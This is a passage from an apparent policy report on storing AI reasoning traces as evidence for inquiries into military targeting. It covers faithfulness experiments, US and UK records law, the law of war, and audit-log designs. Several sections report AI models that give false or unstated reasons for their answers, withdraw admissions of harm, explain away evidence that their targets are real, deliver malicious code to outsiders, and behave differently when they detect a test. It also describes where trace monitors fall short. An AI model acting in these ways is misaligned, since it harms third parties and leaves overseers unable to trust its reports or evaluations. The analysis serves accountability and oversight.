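It would be much easier to ask the model whether the remark had affected its advice. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested questions of this sort in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* by first putting the reason for an answer into the trace. They asked three open-weight models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which nearly always included Einstein. They then began the trace with a sentence telling the model to avoid him, and the model continued as if it had written the sentence itself.

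Some of the planted reasons were mild, such as the claim that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Others were extreme and declared a hatred of humans. Planting them reduced the share of lists that included the expected name from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the kind of reason. The researchers then asked each model why the name was missing and counted how often it gave the planted reason as its own.

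| Model | Gave a mild reason when asked | Gave an extreme reason when asked |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

Most of the other replies gave a plausible reason unrelated to the planted one, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields. An investigator who read only such a reply would have no cause to doubt it.

The figures for DeepSeek-R1 are probably somewhat too low. The researchers asked the question after all 30,000 runs with a planted reason, but R1 had kept the expected name in 44% of the runs with a mild reason, so it had no omission to explain in those. If every admission came from the other 56%, R1 gave the mild reason in about 63% of the runs where it had omitted the name. The same correction raises the figure for extreme reasons only slightly, to about 7%.

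Those figures matter more for an inquiry, because the influences it most needs to find are often improper. Qwen3-235B gave the planted reason about four times as often when the reason was mild as when it was extreme. A model's answers to an investigator might readily mention its reliance on a database label but not that it followed the commander. This is an extrapolation, because the commander's remark was in the prompt, not in the model's trace. In a small case study, Hao and colleagues found that when they put the instruction in the user's prompt, the model attributed the omission to the user's request. But the commander's remark was an opinion, not a request, and a model may treat the two differently.

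Many chat systems also delete the earlier trace before the next question, so the model writes its explanation without even seeing the trace that an investigator has on file.

Anthropic's investigators questioned Claude at many points in the stored transcripts and found that the wording of a question affected the answers. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its replies to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question came as a private note that operators would not read. When it acknowledged possible harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced what it was doing in 7%.

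The research model's answers were more forthcoming. When the investigators told it that it had accepted evidence of a simulation too easily and explained away evidence to the contrary, its replies conceded the bias at least partly every time. The question was leading, so it is hard to know how many of these concessions the model would also have made to a false accusation. In 225 of 300 replies, the model indicated that it would not proceed against a real target. In 210 of those, it continued with its task, usually after arguing that the targets were simulated.

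Questioning the model is still useful if investigators treat its replies as data about the model. Järviniemi and colleagues compared Mythos 5's answers about the maintainer with what it did from the same starting point, rather than taking the answers as an account of why it had attacked, and found that they did not match its behavior. For the warehouse, investigators could ask 100 copies of the model whether a commander's expectation is evidence about a building. If nearly all answered no, and the remark still added 55 points, investigators would know that the model could state the right principle without following it.

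### Readings from inside the network

Running the model again with a changed input can measure how much that input affects the answer, but it does not show how the network uses the input. Researchers with access to the model's internal values can look for signs that the trace omits or contradicts information represented in the network.

Anthropic used two tools for this. One turns the model's internal values at a point in the text into a paragraph of English, and the other scores how closely those values resemble the ones that usually come before a particular word. The investigators examined 234 actions for which Mythos 5's trace referred to the environment as simulated. In 44 of them (19%), the first tool's output suggested the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text suggested this.

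Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the first tool's readings can include made-up details and the second tool only scores single words. In some of the model's replies to questions, the first tool also gave readings such as "building a justification for continuing". These might only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, tried to turn internal values into a general test for unfaithful traces. They took questions for which they had both a faithful and an unfaithful trace and measured how the internal values differed at each layer and stage. Comparing traces for the same question helps to remove differences that come only from the question's subject. They then translated the differences into words using the Jacobian lens, which estimates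 which words an internal state makes the model more likely to write. A simple classifier scored new traces by which of these words appeared in the internal values, where they appeared and how they changed during the trace.

The researchers report balanced accuracy, which is

(share of faithful traces classified correctly + share of unfaithful traces classified correctly) ÷ 2

Averaged over five sets of questions, the classifier scored 74.9% on a Qwen3 model and 73.7% on a Llama 3.1 model, where guessing would score 50%. A language model that judged the Qwen3 traces from their text alone averaged 57.5%. So the internal values contain considerable information that a reader can't get from the text.

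This would not be enough to settle an individual case. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 75% of faithful traces and 75% of unfaithful ones. If half of the traces like the warehouse one are unfaithful, a verdict of "unfaithful" raises the chance that this trace is unfaithful from 50% to 75%. If only one in ten is unfaithful, the verdict raises the chance from 10% to 25%, and the trace is still probably faithful. The classifier also learns from labelled traces, so it can reproduce mistakes in the labels. Even a correct verdict would not identify the commander's remark as the missing influence. Investigators might use the classifier to choose which stored traces to replay.

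### What could stand in the way

The model an inquiry needs may no longer be available. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for new models to reach its users within 30 days of public release. The deadline does not require anyone to remove old models, but suppliers retire versions, and a military has little reason to keep running a model its staff no longer use. Inquiries are much slower. The Pentagon has not released its findings on the Minab strike after nine months, and reporters were asking about the strike that killed al-Rawi two years after it happened.

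Using the successor instead could give a badly wrong answer. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios based on the AISI incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. Anyone investigating the incident with Mythos 5.1 would have concluded that such an attack was almost impossible. The rate can also rise in newer models, as it did from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

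Databases also change. If an attack on the warehouse went wrong, someone would probably correct the warehouse's entry within days. A replay that searched the live database a month later would retrieve the corrected entry, and the model might well answer "unclear". Investigators could then wrongly conclude that the original answer had been a random lapse. They need the documents as the system first retrieved them, so someone has to decide what to store before anyone knows there will be an inquiry.

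With a closed model, only the supplier can restore an old version or read its internal values, and the supplier has an interest in the result. Anthropic's change of mind between July and September suggests that a company can correct itself in public, but also that an inquiry should not rely on the company's first account. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate its incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. A military could ask for similar terms in its contract, before an inquiry needs them. A military that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep a copy and examine it without the supplier's help.

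Targeting files are mostly classified, so outside experts may not be able to see the input. AISI and Anthropic faced a milder version of this problem because their transcripts contained sensitive information about real people. They agreed that a few researchers on each side could analyse the full transcripts and a larger group could read redacted ones. But redacting a file changes the input to a replay. Cleared staff could run the model on the original and redacted versions of the warehouse file and compare the answers. If the model answered "likely" about as often on both versions, with and without the remark, outsiders could reasonably work from the redacted one.

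Models may also behave differently when a replay looks like a test. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the incident because it described the setting as simulated in its traces too often for them to trust the results. In the 100 scenarios, it wrote in its traces that the tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs. Such a model might attack more freely than in real use, because nobody could get hurt. But a model that writes in its trace that its conduct is being tested might behave better than usual. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks changes in training may have improved the newer Claude models, while AISI cannot rule out that they were better at recognising the evaluation.

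Careful design can reduce the problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built simulated tasks that the models they tested could not reliably distinguish from real deployment data. The warehouse replay should be even easier to make realistic, because the officer asked one question and the stored input is genuine. If the system retrieved all its documents before the model began to write, the restored file contains nothing that would reveal the replay. The risk is greater if the model searched for documents while writing, since a new run may request something the original never did, and investigators would have to invent the result. Investigators should search the replay traces for any mention of a test or simulation and count these mentions separately for each version of the file. If they are much more common with one version, part of the 55 points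 could come from the replay itself.

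## What records rules and the law of war require to be kept

An inquiry can run a replay test only if someone has kept the file that the model received. In the United States, the Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions. The National Archives, which oversees federal record-keeping, has recently explained how the Act applies to AI, and the Army has its own, stricter instructions. Neither the Archives' guidance nor the Army's instructions mention reasoning traces, so a records officer has to decide how the general terms apply to traces.

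### When AI text becomes a federal record

The National Archives sent federal agencies its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* with a cover memo dated 21 August 2026. The guidance starts from the Act's two-part definition of a record. An agency must have made or received the information in connection with public business, and must have preserved it, or have good reason to, as evidence of the agency's decisions and activities or because the data are valuable.

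Using an AI platform therefore does not in itself create a federal record, but what officials do with the text afterwards can. Agencies should consider, among other things, whether officials relied on the text to make a decision, circulated it, or brought it into agency systems. The AI's answer is very probably a record if an officer copies "military use likely" into the warehouse's target file and the commander acts on it, but probably not if the officer asked out of curiosity and never used the reply.

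Whether a trace is a federal record also depends on where it is kept. An agency does not necessarily "receive" text that an outside platform such as ChatGPT or Claude generates and merely stores. The agency receives the text when it downloads it, or otherwise captures it in an agency system, and uses it for official purposes. If the officer gets a summary and the raw trace stays on the supplier's servers, the trace may therefore never become a federal record. A platform that a contractor runs for the military is harder to classify, because the Act also covers material that contractors create on an agency's behalf.

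Many AI products can keep an audit trail, a log of users' queries and results. According to the National Archives, an audit trail does not become a record merely because the AI system retains it. In one of its examples, the log of an employee's AI use becomes a federal record when a security department captures it and uses it to investigate the employee's suspected misuse of resources.

This approach is a problem for an inquiry into the warehouse, which would seek a log made weeks or months before the inquiry began. The log might become a record only when the inquiry captured it, and the agency might have been free to delete it until then.

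Under the second part of the definition, material that an agency needs for legal or business purposes is a record even if no retention policy covers it. The National Archives gives the example of staff who use AI to search for documents requested by the public. Their agency may decide that they must keep the prompts in the case file because it may later have to explain the search in a sworn statement. A military could apply the same reasoning to a strike it may have to explain.

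The guidance protects the model much less. Commercial software is probably not a federal record unless the agency or its contractor has significantly modified it. So an agency could keep every document about the warehouse and still lose the model version needed for a replay.

### What the Army requires

A year earlier, the U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025) had set stricter requirements. The Army's chief information officer signed the memo, which *Army CIO Issues Guidance on AI Compliance With Records Management, FOIA* (Edwards, 2025) dates to 26 August. The people responsible for a system must capture and manage "all aspects of the AI interaction", including input, output, iteration and feedback. A reasoning trace is AI-generated content in any ordinary sense, so they should capture it if their platform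 receives it. The memo gives no instructions for cases where the supplier withholds the trace.

System owners may not have to keep every trace they capture. One sentence in the memo requires them to retain all user interactions, including prompts and AI-generated content, as official records. But a later list requires them to identify which elements qualify as official records and check them against retention schedules, the approved lists of how long to keep each kind of record. The two passages are easiest to reconcile if owners first capture everything and then decide what to keep.

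An owner could therefore decide that traces need to be kept only briefly, and then delete them. The memo also requires owners to document their criteria and reasons for such decisions, so an inquiry that found the traces missing should at least find an explanation of why the Army had not kept them.

The memo still appears to be in force, since it applies until the Army supersedes or rescinds it and no replacement has been found. It is due for review by 1 October each year. The U.S. Army's *Amendment to Army Policy on Privacy and Cybersecurity Training Frequency* (2026) reduced this training to once every five years, which affects the memo's paragraph on training but not its rules on capture.

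It covers only Army headquarters, commands, the National Guard and the Reserve. This includes CENTCOM's Army component but not CENTCOM itself, the joint command that ran the strikes in Iraq and Iran.

The newer National Archives guidance does not loosen the Army's rules. It leaves each agency to decide what counts as a record based on its own needs and practices, and tells agencies to ask whether they must keep the material to meet business or legal obligations. The Army's memo arguably creates such an obligation.

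### Working notes or part of the advice?

Agencies may destroy a federal record only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. One existing schedule covers intermediary records, those used to create a later record, and allows agencies to destroy them as soon as the later record exists.

A trace fits this description well. The model writes it before the answer and at least sometimes uses it to reach that answer, which becomes the later record in the target file. A records officer might go further and compare an unread trace to a person's rough notes. Notes that nobody circulates or relies on in a decision are not records, and the agency can throw them away without a schedule.

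Treating traces as intermediary records gives an agency the best case for deleting some of the most informative ones. When a model cannot plan a convoy's route without writing out the steps, its trace is unusually good evidence of how it reached the answer, but it is also the clearest example of material used to create a later record.

On the other reading, the trace is part of the advice. AI outputs that an agency saves in its own system and uses for official business are likely to be records, and the agency must keep them for as long as other products of that kind. Suppose the officer opened the warehouse trace, read that the database entry was years old, and weighed that doubt before recommending the target. The trace then informed the decision as an annex to a written intelligence assessment would. A supporter of this reading can add that agencies' policies on AI records must allow proper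 scrutiny by Congress.

If the officer read the trace, the second interpretation is clearly stronger. If nobody opened it, the first is defensible, and a busy records officer would probably choose it. When a trace has been summarized, an agency could treat the raw trace as an intermediary record for the summary. It could then delete the raw trace, including the sentence "I will treat the label as current", and keep only the summary, which omitted that sentence.

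The table applies the guidance to the warehouse. The sorting is an inference, since the National Archives gives no military examples.

| Material | Probable status | When the agency could delete it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer, copied into the target file | Record | When the schedule for target files allows |
| The prompt, saved and used officially | Record | Possibly once the answer is on file, if it is intermediary |
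| A trace or summary that the officer relied on | Record, as part of the output | At the same time as the answer |
| A raw trace that nobody opened | Disputed | Possibly once the answer is on file |
| The platform's general log | Not a record merely because the system retains it | Possibly at any time before someone captures it for official use |
| An unmodified commercial model | Not a record | At any time |

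The second row may matter most because the commander's remark appears only in the prompt. If the agency treated the prompt as intermediary too, it could lawfully delete the only written evidence of the remark.

### Gone before the inquiry opens

Suppose the officer asks about the warehouse on 1 March and files the answer the same day. The platform deletes the trace that night as an intermediary record. The attack takes place on 10 March, soldiers reach the building in May and find flour, and an inquiry opens in June. By then the trace has been gone for three months, and if it counts as an intermediary record, nobody has broken the Federal Records Act.

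The agency could also have classified the trace as a transitory record, meaning one it needs for less than 180 days and doesn't need to meet a legal or financial obligation. Staff may destroy such records once they no longer need them. Even if staff had kept the trace for the full 180 days, it would have been gone long before reporters asked CENTCOM about the al-Rawi strike.

There is a good argument that a military's targeting records cannot be transitory because it needs them to meet legal obligations, but the agency would have to accept that argument before it deleted anything. Other law may also require preservation. The guidance covers only the Federal Records Act and expressly excludes e-discovery, the process of finding and handing over electronic evidence in litigation. An order to preserve evidence, if issued before deletion, could protect a trace that the Act would let an agency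 delete.

The duty to keep records continues after the software is replaced. The U.S. Army's *Army Records Management for Decommissioning Systems* (2025) requires the Army to preserve electronic information generated in the course of business, according to a retention schedule. But if the schedule lets the Army destroy a trace on the day the answer is filed, the trace may no longer exist when the system is retired.

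### What a commander must check

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has never ratified the Protocol. But *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), a Völkerrechtsblog article by the legal researcher Natali Gbele, notes that the duty is also customary law, which binds states that have not ratified the Protocol.

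"Feasible" means what is practicable or possible at the time and in the circumstances of the attack. What is feasible varies with the available information, the time for checking it and the technical means. No fixed list of checks applies to every strike. A commander who attacks from a distance usually depends on intelligence that others have gathered, but must still assess how reliable it is.

Article 57 does not require anyone to keep a log or a reasoning trace. Records matter later, when an inquiry has to establish what the commander knew and what else the staff could have checked. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) explains that the legal test is whether a commander's assessment was reasonable on the information available. An attack may be unlawful if the commander knew, or should have known, that the target might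 be civilian.

For the warehouse, the answer could depend on whether the officer saw the raw trace or only the summary. Unless the attack was urgent, an officer who had read the doubts in the raw trace would find it hard to explain why nobody asked for a new picture. If the officer saw only the summary, an inquiry should judge the decision without assuming that the officer knew of those doubts.

Even a perfectly faithful trace of the model's reasoning would show nothing about what the officer knew if it stayed on the supplier's servers.

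Storing such a trace without recording who saw it could even be unfair to the officer. Investigators who read the doubts about the label might assume that the officer had also read them and ignored them.

Text that an officer did not see can still bear on what the officer should have known. If the full trace was one click away, an inquiry could ask whether a careful officer would have opened it, given the time available and the number of other targets. The same question applies to the database entry, which showed its date. Woodcock and Dorsey relay a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst's account that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. An officer who knew of such a rule would have had reason to check the date regardless of what the model wrote.

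The law also applies to how commanders set up the platform. Gbele cites a report on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, prepared for the international tribunal that tried crimes committed there. The report emphasised that commanders must establish an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets. A screen that removed the age of every database entry would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

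Gbele would extend the commander's duty further, arguing that when a staff uses AI to select or assess targets, verifying a target includes critically assessing the system's reliability. This is her reading of Article 57, and states may not share it. If an inquiry accepted it, test results would become part of the legal case. For example, a commander who had seen a report that the model tended to follow senior officers' opinions would have had good reason not to treat its agreement as confirmation.

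The time available is also disputed. Völkerrechtsblog reports that nearly 2,000 targets were struck in the first four days of the Iran war, while Woodcock and Dorsey put the number at about 5,000. That averages one every three minutes or one every 70 seconds, although many teams must have been working at once. Woodcock and Dorsey worry that such a pace could become the standard for what is reasonable, and that a check could then be judged infeasible because the system left no time for it. Timestamps in the interaction log would help an inquiry find out whether the enemy forced the staff to hurry or the staff chose to.

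### British rules on AI advice

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) is the ministry's main policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. It expressly covers AI in decision-support tools, including those that develop courses of action or plan logistics. It does not cover common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot when their output carries little risk.

Staff must clearly state when they use AI to produce a document or image. If that statement stays with the product, it provides the kind of link missing in the al-Rawi case. For high-risk products, the person who owns the risk of a decision should also have access to relevant information about how the AI was developed, used and assured.

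Another paragraph covers AI systems that advise an operator. The ministry wants alternative sources of information and their provenance identified, to show how much the AI may influence the operator's decision. In the warehouse case, a list of other sources would show whether the officer had anything to go on besides the model's answer. If the only other source was the database entry that the model had cited, the officer had no independent check.

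The ministry accepts that it may be difficult or impossible to explain in understandable terms how an AI system reached an individual decision. It therefore does not expect an explanation of every output, and relies on testing to establish the overall risk. That is consistent with the experiments on traces, but people investigating an attack need to know about a particular answer. Under the policy, documentation should follow existing rules for software in the area where the military uses it, so how long the ministry would keep a trace depends on those rules. AI Knowledge Tree's *JSP 936* page lists a second part of the policy, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, as unavailable to the public.

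### Bills before Congress

American lawmakers proposed several rules for military AI records in 2026. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers AI that combines intelligence or recommends targets for lethal operations. Before the military could use such a system in operations, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that its logging and record retention were good enough for investigations and after-action reviews. The bill does not specify which text the logs must contain.

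It would also give the responsible decision-makers access to the information they need to understand the basis for important recommendations, "to the extent technically feasible". A supplier might offer the reasoning trace for this purpose, but the commander's remark would not appear in the warehouse trace.

Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), is more specific. It would require records of target selection data, "decision logic" and human operators' actions, sufficient for a review after an attack. The requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the bill does not define decision logic, which could mean the rules of a ranking algorithm, the score it gave a building, or a language model's trace. The records of operators' actions may be the most useful to an inquiry, because they could show whether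 an operator opened the longer explanation or dismissed an alert.

The Senate Armed Services Committee put similar wording into its draft of the annual defence bill in June. The draft would require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A House subcommittee's text from May, in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policies, with "appropriate requirements for auditability, traceability, and accountability".

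That text clearly covers software that only advises, since it names systems for operational planning, target development and recommending engagements. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organisation, calling this extension a "big change" because the Pentagon's existing directive concerns autonomy in weapons.

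None of these proposals was law by mid-October, when the full House had passed its defence bill but the full Senate had not yet passed its committee's version, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. But the Pentagon's rules could change without Congress. A presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*.

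The previous year's defence act is already law, and it requires the Pentagon to develop, by June 2027, a common way of assessing its AI models. The assessment covers areas including performance, testing and development documents, so it could help an inquiry judge a model's general reliability. But the Pentagon only has to assess "major" systems, which Basumallik and colleagues describe as those with at least 500 users a year. A specialised targeting tool used by a small staff could have fewer.

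The House subcommittee's text would also require a registry that tracks the version history of AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms. An inquiry could use the registry to find out which version had advised on the warehouse, but the provision does not require anyone to keep that version available to run in a replay test.

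## What to store and how to label it

Current rules leave a military considerable freedom in how it handles reasoning traces. It could keep them as explanations of the model's advice or as technical data marked as unverified. It could also keep the interaction log and discard the traces, or rely on the decision record that the responsible officer writes.

### Four policies

Anyone who may have to answer for a decision can reasonably be expected to record their reasons, and the case for keeping traces as explanations starts there. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) proposes that software agents record the options they considered, the ones they took, and their justifications. If an agent chooses from a library of plans, its list of options could come directly from the data the program used. A language model, however, generates the list as text, which may not match how it arrived at its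 choice.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also tells developers to log reasoning traces, including how retrieved information influenced decisions. The planted-cue experiments found that traces often leave such influences out. In the warehouse case, relying on the trace for this information would encourage investigators to blame the database label and overlook the commander's remark. Even researchers commonly treat traces as explanations. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) cites a survey in which roughly 25% of papers on chains of thought took the text as evidence of how the model works, with higher rates in fields such as medicine. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls audits unsound if they rely on traces that do not reflect the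 model's computation.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) make the best case for keeping traces as unverified data in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They want developers and deployers to store complete inputs and outputs by default, including traces, and to share them with investigators on request. They also warn that written reasoning is not always faithful. They illustrate how traces could help with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. It is unclear from the public reports whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. A trace could suggest which happened, and investigators could then test that explanation.

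In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) leave traces out of their recorder for AI agents. They object that traces vary between suppliers and versions, that they raise privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that a supplier's contract may forbid customers to log them. A contractual ban is a real obstacle, though a defence ministry can negotiate the terms. The variation is a weak reason to leave traces out, because it also makes a lost trace hard to replace.

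Their recorder stores eight things about each action: what the model proposed, which automatic checks ran, who approved it, what the software executed, what changed, which sources it used, which software versions were running, and who delegated the task. It does not store the user's prompt, so a military would have to add that to preserve the commander's remark. Investigators who had the prompt, the sources and the same model version could still run a replay test without the trace. But if the officer had opened a trace that was not kept, the log would record only the click, and investigators could not read the text the officer had opened.

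A military that keeps only the officer's record ends up relying on it alone, though few people argue for that policy. A Dutch air strike on an ISIS bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, shows the danger. The strike, on the night of 2–3 June 2015, killed at least 70 civilians. According to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025), the Dutch detachment commander ticked "no" on the after-action report's question about suspected civilian harm, because he had not seen "hard evidence". As a result, other accountability procedures never started.

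The ministry later told a commission of inquiry that Dutch video from the morning after the strike had been recorded over. It has since acknowledged in a letter to parliament that the video was in the mission's archive throughout the inquiry (Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026)). The video turned up in March 2025, two months after the commission reported. A second commission blamed misunderstandings, staff changes and confused terminology, and found no sign that anyone had hidden the video on purpose. Its work also helped to establish what the commander knew when he filled in the form, which could not be determined from the form alone.

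The table compares the policies on the three questions an inquiry asks. It assumes that a military that keeps traces also keeps the interaction log.

| Policy | What text did the model produce? | What did the staff see and rely on? | Why did the model give this advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces as explanations | Full text | The log covers what they saw | A ready answer that may be false |
| Traces as unverified data | Full text | The log covers what they saw | Leads to test by replay |
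| Log without traces | The answer only | The log covers it, unless someone opened the trace | Replay is possible, with fewer leads |
| Officer's record alone | Whatever the officer copied | The officer's own account | No evidence |

For what the staff relied on, an inquiry would need the officer's account under any of these policies.

### Recording events and approvals

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a running record of how an organisation builds, changes and uses a language model. Small pieces of software add an entry for each event, such as a test, a deployment or a change of settings. Each entry has a time, an actor, an event type and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. People also add entries for approvals and for waivers of normal safeguards, giving the name of the person responsible, the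 reasons, and any limits on what the approval or waiver covers.

One of their examples is a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank could use the record to establish which model version was running, which instructions it had, and who had approved its release. It would still have to analyse other logs and interview staff to find out why this customer received bad advice.

In the warehouse case, such a record could show that someone changed the system's standing instructions a week before the officer's question, or that the military had approved the model for summarising reports but never for judging buildings. An inquiry could act on the missing approval without knowing how the model reasoned. It could use a replay test to check whether the changed instructions affected the model's answer. Ojewale and colleagues accept that their design offers "chronological and structural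 traceability but not causal explanation".

Their demonstration software stores a hash of each request and response, with an optional short preview. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and nobody can read the text back from it. Investigators with only the hash could confirm that a copy of the prompt was genuine, but could not discover the commander's remark. The design allows links to fuller logs under stricter access controls, and a military would need to keep those logs too.

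### Recording claims and evidence

Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE* (Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence), distrust reasoning traces because they think a trace can sound plausible without having produced the answer. They replace free prose with a record that has fields for the claim, its type, the evidence, the assumption that connects the evidence to the claim, objections, missing evidence, and a verdict. The system may not carry out a plan or save a memory until a record with a verdict exists. Nobody can overwrite a record, so corrections become new versions.

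Chang and Chang illustrate this kind of record with a flood rescue. A prediction program gives a boat a 0.92 chance of success by the northern channel, but its own scores indicate that the situation is unlike those it can predict reliably. The verdict in the record is to defer, and a current observation of the channel is listed as missing. A drone then finds debris there, the verdict in a new version of the record is to reject the route, and the boat takes a southern detour. The numbers are invented, and Chang and Chang leave a proper trial to future work.

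A TRACE record for the warehouse might look like this:

- Claim: the warehouse is in military use now.
- Evidence: a database entry, years old, labels it an ammunition store.
- Connecting assumption: the building's use has not changed.
- Objection: a recent report of food distribution.
- Missing: current imagery.
- Verdict: defer.

This could have helped before the attack, because someone would have had to order the picture or override the verdict under their own name. It is much weaker as evidence of what caused the model's answer. Any program may write the record, including the language model in a single step. If the model fills in the fields after answering, they contain a tidier after-the-fact explanation. The commander's remark is not evidence about the building, so a proper record would leave it out even if it had influenced the model.

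TRACE has fields for causes, but they cover causal claims about the world, such as whether destroying a bridge would delay a convoy. Chang and Chang also propose removing important evidence to see whether the verdict changes. That test, rather than the record, would provide some evidence of what caused the verdict, but removing listed items cannot expose an unlisted influence. Chang and Chang acknowledge that automatic checks on a record "verify field consistency, not field truth".

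### What tamper-proof storage can show

After the Minab strike, the legal researcher Marta Bo suggested that blockchain-based audit trails could help investigators (Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026)). A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers, so no single party can secretly rewrite it.

The usual method begins with a chain of hashes. Each entry's hash covers both its own text and the previous hash:

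hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone changes "years old" to "recent" in entry 40, the entry's hash no longer matches the stored one. A forger who controlled the whole log could recompute every hash from entry 40 onwards, so someone outside has to hold a later hash for comparison. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish one 32-byte hash on a blockchain for every batch of events, and none of the content. In their tests on a 10,000-event log, the chain alone caught nine of ten edits, missing a change to the last entry. Adding a hash for each batch caught all ten. Only the published hashes exposed a complete rival version of the log. The researchers estimate the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network.

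They consider write-once storage with a hash chain enough for internal audits, and recommend a blockchain when the parties have not agreed on who will hold the hashes. A national archive or a court could hold a military's hashes instead. A public ledger could also leak information. If a headquarters published a hash after every 100 events, an enemy could see its activity rise before an attack. Publishing hashes at fixed times would avoid this.

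A matching hash shows that a text has not changed since the system sealed it, but it is not evidence that the text was true. At Minab, a tamper-proof log would have preserved the outdated database entry.

Sealing a log also does not show that it is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that an action that bypasses their recorder leaves no entry. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows how a separate record can help, using an invented firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, and the mail server recorded the delivery, but the server that issues permissions has no record of a permission. Sealing the agent's log would have protected the confirmation without revealing that the permission was missing. A military could similarly compare its AI platform's log with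 a separate system's list of the targets the military attacked. Zhao also notes that even a valid approval does not establish what the approver understood.

### A record for the warehouse

The sample below stores the trace in a separate field from the input, the answer and the officer's reasons. Investigators can use the last column to check one writer's entry against another's.

| Field | Entry for the warehouse | Written by |
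|---|---|---|
| Time and user | 1 March, 14:05; targeting officer, day shift | Login system |
| Question | Is this warehouse in military use? | Officer |
| Model | Exact version, settings and standing instructions | Platform |
| Documents | Copies of the old database entry and the recent food report, with dates | Source databases |
| Other input | The commander's remark, and where it came from | Platform |
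| Searches | No search for later inspections | Search software |
| Answer | "Military use likely" | Model |
| Screen | Summary displayed at 14:06; full trace not opened | Display software |
| Model text before the answer | Complete raw trace, with warning label | Model |
| Test results | How often this version's traces omit an opinion that changed the answer | Testing team |
| Decision | Grounds, independent sources, and why the officer did not wait for imagery | Officer |
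| Seal | Hash of the other fields | Platform; copy held outside the command |

Here the "Searches" field shows that the model wrote "I found no later check" in its trace without searching for one. If the supplier provides only a summary or an encrypted trace, the field should indicate this so that nobody later mistakes a summary for the original.

Recording the user's acknowledgement could strengthen the screen entry. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a system that makes users click to confirm each report. The click is good evidence that the report reached them, though not that they read it.

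A warning label for the trace could read:

> A language model generated this unverified text before its answer. It may omit things that influenced the answer and describe checks that never took place. It is evidence of what the model wrote, but citing it as the reason for the advice requires a separate test. "Screen" shows whether anyone opened it.

The label should be part of the stored text, because officers and lawyers will copy passages into other documents. The field's name matters for the same reason. "Model text before the answer" is clumsy, but calling the field "reasoning" or "explanation" would undermine the label's warning. Whether investigators would heed the label under pressure is unknown, but a military could test this cheaply by giving the same file to two groups of investigators and including the label for only one.

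### What it costs to keep traces

Storage is a weak objection. If a headquarters receives 1,000 recommendations a day, each with a trace of 10,000 tokens at about 4 bytes a token, the traces take up

1,000 × 10,000 × 4 = 40,000,000 bytes

or 40 megabytes a day. That is less than 15 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Saving the model for replay tests takes far more space. An open-weight model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, needs a terabyte, as much as 68 years of these traces.

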